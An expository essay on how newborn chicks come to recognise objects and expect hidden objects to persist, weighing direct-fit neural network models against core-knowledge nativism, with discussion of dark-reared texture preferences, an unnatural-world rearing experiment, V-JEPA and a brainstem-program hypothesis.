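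Evidence about how chicks learn has to come from experiments on chicks. Those with fast, jerky and jumbled objects suggest that chicks use the order in which they see an object's views. But the chicks that Samantha Wood and colleagues tested showed no sign of learning which shape tends to follow another, even though an earlier study had reported such learning in newborn chicks. If they did not learn it, their temporal learning is less generic than the name suggests, and may work mainly on gradual changes, such as one view of an object turning into the next.

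### Direct fit

The theory behind the revised conclusion comes from Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, who argued in 2020 that brains learn by "direct fit". A direct-fit learner has a very large number of adjustable connections, and it changes them little by little until its responses fit the data. It has no small set of rules or building blocks of the kind many theories in psychology look for, such as the simple geometric shapes that Irving Biederman thought people use to recognise objects. According to Pandey and colleagues, if a direct-fit learner gets enough data, its representations will come to reflect the objects and scenes that produced the images.

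A simple case shows how fitting differs from knowing a rule. Suppose a box 8 cm wide and 4 cm deep turns in front of a distant observer. Its visible width at angle θ is:

width = 8|cos θ| + 4|sin θ|

A learner that knows this rule can calculate the width at any angle, while one that fits data could store the width at every second degree from 0 to 60 and draw straight lines between the stored points. At 31 degrees, it would predict 8.9 cm, which is correct to within a hundredth of a centimetre. But if it extended its last line to 150 degrees, it would predict a width of about zero, when the true width is again 8.9 cm.

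Fitting therefore works well where the learner has many samples, which is why Pandey and colleagues stress how many views a newborn collects. The 2013 test was harder than filling gaps between familiar views, because 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges lay outside the arc that the chick or network had seen. To succeed there, a network must have learned features that are also useful at unfamiliar angles. The theory allows for this but does not predict how far outside the familiar arc the features will remain useful.

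Pandey and colleagues compare direct fit to natural selection. In their analogy, a network's random starting weights provide variation and training selects among them, though nothing in the process understands objects. The comparison is loose, because backpropagation calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss. Natural selection acts on many individuals that differ by chance, and nothing determines beforehand which changes would help.

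A better argument for the direct fit theory is that it makes "learning" precise. Psychologists often define learning as any functional change that results from experience, which excludes very little. A fitting model is a program, so researchers can run it in a given environment and see what it learns. This makes each model easy to refute, but direct fit in general is not, because researchers can replace a failed network with one that has a different objective or architecture. Pandey and colleagues say they intend to search the whole class of fitting models this way.

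### Proteins, fish and bodies

Justin Wood takes the idea further in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, comparing the developing brain to a folding protein. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into a shape that minimises its free energy, so genes do not have to specify the final shape directly. Wood proposes that brains also develop their structure by minimising free energy, in their case by reducing errors in predicting what comes next. He says his networks, which he calls "blank slate" models, have developed object recognition, imprinting and social behaviour without any innate primitives. He says the same of number, navigation and language, citing a forthcoming chapter of his own.

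The analogy with proteins doesn't favour a blank slate as clearly as this suggests. Genes determine the order of a protein's amino acids, and that order determines which shapes have low energy. Two proteins in the same cell fold differently because their sequences differ. If brains are like proteins, inherited structure could strongly influence how they develop. Wood does write that brains develop through an interaction between genes and experience, and according to Brain Inspired, he thinks the debate between nativists and empiricists should give way to a view that embraces both.

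Minimising prediction error also describes some of the models poorly. The laboratory's artificial fish followed their companions because their curiosity reward came from views they predicted badly. Wood gives the opposite explanation for shoaling, that a fish staying close to its neighbours can predict their movements better and so meets fewer surprises.

In her 2026 talk, Samantha Wood paired general-purpose networks with "domain-optimized bodies". This pairing puts some of the inborn structure in the body instead of the network. Evolution shaped a chick's eyes, legs and neck, and they limit what the chick can see and do from its first day. A nativist could accept that a chick has a general-purpose visual learner in such a body and still say that the animal as a whole hatches with a good deal of preparation for its world.

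### Core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge is the best-known nativist account of how infants understand objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe core knowledge as a set of evolutionarily old systems, innate or early-developing, that specialise in basic features of the world such as objects, space, number and agents. On this account, infants expect from the start that objects go on existing out of sight and move along connected paths, and these expectations guide their learning.

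Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. They then put a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the other, it kept going through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, as they would if they expected the box still to be there.

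*Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995) reports another experiment, in which four-month-olds watched motion behind two narrow screens. In some displays, an object passed behind one screen, crossed the gap in view and came out from behind the other. In others, nothing appeared in the gap, so a single object could have made the trip only by jumping across it. The infants' looking times to displays of one or two objects suggested that they had taken the continuous motion for one object and the interrupted motion for two.

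Infants of four or five months have had a lot of visual experience, so these results do not show that the expectations are inborn. Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015), in *Perception of Object Persistence*, also dispute that infants are reasoning from knowledge at all. They propose that young infants perceive an object as persisting only when several visual cues support this, and that older infants need fewer.

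In 2013, Wood tested whether chicks could recognise a shape from a new angle. He did not test core knowledge in Spelke's sense, which is mainly about keeping track of an object as it moves and disappears from view. A network that learns to tell two shapes apart therefore counts against Wood's original claim more than against Spelke's.

### What chicks prefer before they have seen anything

Giorgio Vallortigara, Elisabetta Versace and other researchers have argued for a different kind of inborn knowledge. They report that chicks without visual experience prefer to approach some things, including face-like patterns and objects that seem to move by themselves. In the wild, such preferences would lead a chick towards a hen before it had learned what its mother looked like. The chick still has to learn, but these preferences influence what it learns about.

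In *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics* (2026), Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues looked for predispositions towards patterns much simpler than a face. They made textures by arranging black and white pixels according to different statistical rules. A one-point texture differs only in how many pixels are bright. In a two-point texture, neighbouring pixels tend to match, which makes lines. Three-point rules make L-shaped corners, and four-point rules make rectangles. In white noise, every pixel is independent of the others.

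The textures were chosen based on the theory of efficient coding, which holds that a visual system with limited resources should be most sensitive to the features that vary most in natural scenes. Two-point patterns vary most from place to place, followed by four-point and then three-point patterns. Earlier experiments had found the same order in how well people and rats could tell the textures from noise. Those people and rats had grown up seeing, so they could have learned this pattern of sensitivity.

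Zanon and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and, after a brief check of their sex in dim light, let each one choose between a texture and white noise. They measured the preference as:

preference index = (time near texture − time near noise) ÷ (time near texture + time near noise)

An index of 0 means no preference. For the one-point texture, the index after five minutes was 0.56 for females and 0.66 for males, so both spent far more time near the brighter pattern. The chicks also distinguished the two-point texture from noise throughout the 15 minutes and the four-point texture from the sixth minute on. They showed no reliable preference for the three-point texture, so the results follow the order that efficient coding predicts.

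Males avoided the two-point texture from the start, while females approached it at first and then moved towards the noise. The chicks could evidently see the difference, but they did not simply prefer the pattern. To measure discrimination in either direction, Zanon and colleagues reversed the scores of any group that favoured noise and then combined the sexes. With two groups of equal size, this would nearly double the false-positive rate of an ordinary 5% test unless they treated the simulated random choices the same way. Most of the p values were below 0.01, so the main results probably hold. The study was also large, with 671 chicks tested, although the researchers excluded 142 that made no choice.

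Zanon and colleagues checked whether some textures are inherently easier to tell from noise. A linear classifier that counted the patterns in every two-by-two block of pixels distinguished all the types from noise equally well at the same strength. The images alone therefore don't explain the chicks' order of the textures, which the researchers attribute to evolution.

Imprinting changed the result. After living with a texture or with noise for 14 hours, females showed no preference between two-point textures and noise, and they preferred noise to the three-point and four-point textures. Experience can therefore change how an animal responds to a pattern while its inborn sensitivity to that pattern remains.

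These predispositions are compatible with the finding that a generic network can learn from the chamber, since a chick could be sensitive to lines and prefer certain things without knowing about objects or being able to recognise them. But they weaken the claim that a chick hatches with only a generic learner, because they could help it find its object, a task the camera script handled for the passive networks.

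### Chicks raised where hidden objects change places

A direct way to test core knowledge is to give a newborn animal experience that contradicts it. Spelke, Justin Wood, Tomer Ullman, Brian Wood and Samantha Wood did this for object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. They reported the results in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*.

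The first experiment tested whether chicks need to see objects disappear and return to develop the expectation. Eight chicks spent four days with a red, three-lobed object that moved around an otherwise empty virtual room, so nothing passed in front of it. From the fifth day, each test began when the chick walked up to the object. Two virtual screens then rose from the floor, one on either side. In the easier test, the object moved behind one of them. In the harder test, one screen moved to the middle, covered the object and carried it back to the side. The object stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera recorded which screen the chick stood near.

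In the second experiment, eight other chicks repeatedly watched an object go behind one of two screens for four days. The screens dropped after a delay of up to 20 seconds. Four of the chicks lived in a natural world, where the object was always behind the screen it had entered. The other four lived in an unnatural world, where it was always behind the opposite screen. The two worlds were equally predictable. During the tests, the object went behind a screen as before but the screens never dropped, so the chicks could not learn from the tests where it was.

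The table shows how strongly the chicks favoured the screen where the object would be in a natural world. As before, d is the difference between the group's average and chance, divided by the spread among the chicks.

| Rearing and test | Chicks | d, two minutes | d, first minute | Chicks above chance in first minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding; object moves behind screen | 8 | 2.31 | 2.93 | 8 |
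| No hiding; screen carries object away | 8 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 7 |
| Natural world | 4 | 2.29 | 5.59 | 4 |
| Unnatural world | 4 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4 |

Every chick from the unnatural world searched behind the screen where, based on its own experience, the object would not be. The researchers conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists change. They call it a core inductive bias because it let chicks go beyond their experience in the first experiment and stopped them from learning an unnatural rule in the second.

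The second experiment had only four chicks per group, but they completed about 1,660 trials each on average, so the individual results are clear. If the unnatural world had reversed the expectation, the chicks raised in it would have scored below chance, and none did. However, four chicks per group are too few to rule out that thousands of violations weakened the expectation somewhat.

### What a learner that fits its data should have done

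The unnatural world has a simple rule. An object that goes behind the screen on one side comes back on the other side. If each one-minute video contained one hiding event, four days of video would include 5,760 events. A chick awake half the time could have seen about 2,900.

Consider a learner that predicts where the object will reappear by counting. It starts with an expectation of permanence as strong as if it had already seen an object stay put *a* times. After *n* violations, it gives the natural screen a probability of:

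p = a ÷ (a + n)

If its initial expectation is worth 100 observations and it then sees 2,900 violations, p falls to about 3%, so it should go to the opposite screen almost every time. It would keep favouring the natural screen only if its initial expectation were worth more than 2,900 observations or if it stopped learning early.

Modern networks can learn object permanence from ordinary video. Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a network that learns to predict the representation of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. They gave it pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, and measured its surprise as the distance between what it predicted and what followed. V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on a benchmark called IntPhys, but in only 62% on a harder one. A smaller version scored 85.7% on the IntPhys videos about object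 permanence, while untrained networks scored 51.4%. Even versions trained on about a week of video did better than chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can understand such events without built-in core knowledge.

This shows that a general-purpose network can learn the expectation from ordinary video, but not that chicks learn it the same way. The chicks in the first experiment had less to learn from, because they had never seen anything cover their object. Ordinary video is full of objects that pass behind other things, and V-JEPA's training also hides parts of every video for the network to fill in.

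V-JEPA's method also suggests that it would learn the unnatural rule from enough examples, since an object that always changed screens would stop being surprising. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published results for a network raised in the unnatural world. This is the most obvious missing comparison, because it might finally show networks and chicks learning different things from the same input.

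The laboratory's own time-based networks might not learn the rule. ViT-CoT matches frames within about 300 milliseconds of each other, while most of the hiding events lasted several seconds. Few if any of its three-frame windows would contain the object both before it disappeared and after it came back, so the change of screen would barely affect training. A visible jump would fall inside the window. This fits the preprint's report that chicks in earlier experiments developed impaired object permanence after seeing objects move along visibly broken paths, while hidden jumps had no apparent effect. But a network with such a short window would not learn where to search for a hidden object in the natural world either, and it would need some form of memory to search at all.

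The chicks may also have had more evidence for object permanence than the authors acknowledge. They write that these chicks saw "not a single non-violation", which is true of the screens. But a chick also loses sight of an object when it closes its eyes or turns away to eat, and it will often find the object in the same place when it looks back. These events could have taught chicks in both experiments that unseen objects stay where they are. The game engine already responds to a chick's position, so researchers could test this by also tracking its head and moving the object whenever the chick looks away.

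Searching in the right place also does not necessarily show what a chick expects. In the second experiment, a chick could pass by walking to where it last saw the object. That would not work in the harder test of the first experiment, where the chick last saw the object in the middle, but a chick could pass that test by following the moving screen. The chicks in the unnatural world may even have learned the rule and not used it, because during rearing the object soon came back even if they went to the wrong screen.

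### An algorithm that does not learn

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of advanced AI, suggested another explanation in a forum post, *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* (2024). He divides the brain roughly into parts that learn from scratch, such as the cortex, and parts that mainly run inherited programs, such as the brainstem. The preprint attributes the expectation of object permanence to a learning system that has a strong bias or some training before birth. Byrnes thinks it may instead come from a brainstem program that does not learn in this sense.

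Byrnes's candidate is the superior colliculus, known in birds as the optic tectum, which turns an animal's head and eyes towards anything important. He imagines that it keeps a map of the visual field, where each point has a value for how likely it is to contain something worth approaching. New visual input updates the values, and when part of the scene moves, the values move with it. A chick guided by this map would go to the screen that its object went behind, even after thousands of contrary examples, because the examples would change the values on the map but not the rules for updating them.

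The proposal also accounts for the harder test, in which the screen carries the hidden object to one side, because the value at that point on the map would move with the screen. The proposal would also fit the way the chicks' preference faded over two minutes, if the values decay when nothing renews them. Byrnes calls his post quick and poorly researched, and says he could not establish whether the superior colliculus shifts its map as his idea requires.

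Byrnes has a harder time explaining the harm done by visibly broken motion. If the program is fixed, rearing should not impair it. He could reply that such rearing damages something else, such as the chick's ability to recognise its object, so that the program has nothing definite to follow. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to test whether the affected chicks still recognise and want the object when it is in plain view.

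His explanation would also limit what researchers can learn about the brain from the network comparisons. Digital-twin studies compare a chick's behaviour with the output of a learning system. If an inherited program produces part of that behaviour, a network could match the chick's visual learning closely and still behave differently because it lacks the program.

### Training before hatching

The Woods can reply that an expectation present at hatching may still depend on learning. According to the preprint, each retinal wave is a bounded patch that holds together and moves along a connected path. In these respects, it resembles a moving object. A learner that adapted to such waves could be ready for objects before it saw one.

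The paper suggests a mechanism called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection between two neurons strengthens or weakens according to when they fire. As a wave crosses the retina, neighbouring cells fire one after another. This strengthens the connections that link them through the visual system, and the system comes to favour things that are continuous in space and time. The paper also suggests that critical periods might then slow or stop further learning, which would explain why the unnatural world had so little effect.

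Simulations support part of this account. Pandey and colleagues cite work by Raghavan, Thomson and others in which networks grew from a single cell into a layered, CNN-like organisation, guided only by waves and this timing rule. Together with the wave-trained ViTs of 2026, these networks make it plausible that activity before hatching prepares the visual system for edges and shapes. This activity could also produce the sensitivity to lines that Zanon and colleagues found in newly hatched chicks. Testing the wave-trained networks on the same textures would show whether they develop the same order.

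None of these simulations produced object permanence, and it is unclear whether training on waves could. A wave dies away and another later begins elsewhere, unlike an object that passes behind something and reappears. A network trained on waves might therefore learn that moving patches hold together without learning that a patch continues to exist after it disappears.

The critical-period explanation also has a problem. If the critical period for learning about continuity ended by hatching, seeing visibly broken motion afterwards should not impair chicks' object permanence. Perhaps chicks can still learn from what they see directly but not from what they would have to infer about hidden objects, though nobody has shown why a critical period would separate the two.

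If waves do train the expectation, nativists and empiricists could both cite the result as support. The chick would have learned the expectation, in the sense that activity shaped its connections, but not from objects. And because evolution can shape the waves, they would be a way of passing on useful expectations. Spelke and the Woods, who co-wrote the preprint, describe newborn brains as having an object-like bias at the onset of vision. Wood's description of his networks as blank slates applies only before this prenatal training.

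Researchers could separate prenatal training from other inborn structure by changing the waves inside the egg and then testing the chicks on hidden objects. A chick that relied on wave training should search less accurately, while one that relied on a brainstem program like the one Byrnes describes might be unaffected. For comparison, researchers would train a neural network first on normal or altered waves and then in the unnatural world. If the network still searched where it had last seen the object, a generic learner with the right prenatal input would have reproduced the result that is now the strongest evidence against generic learners.
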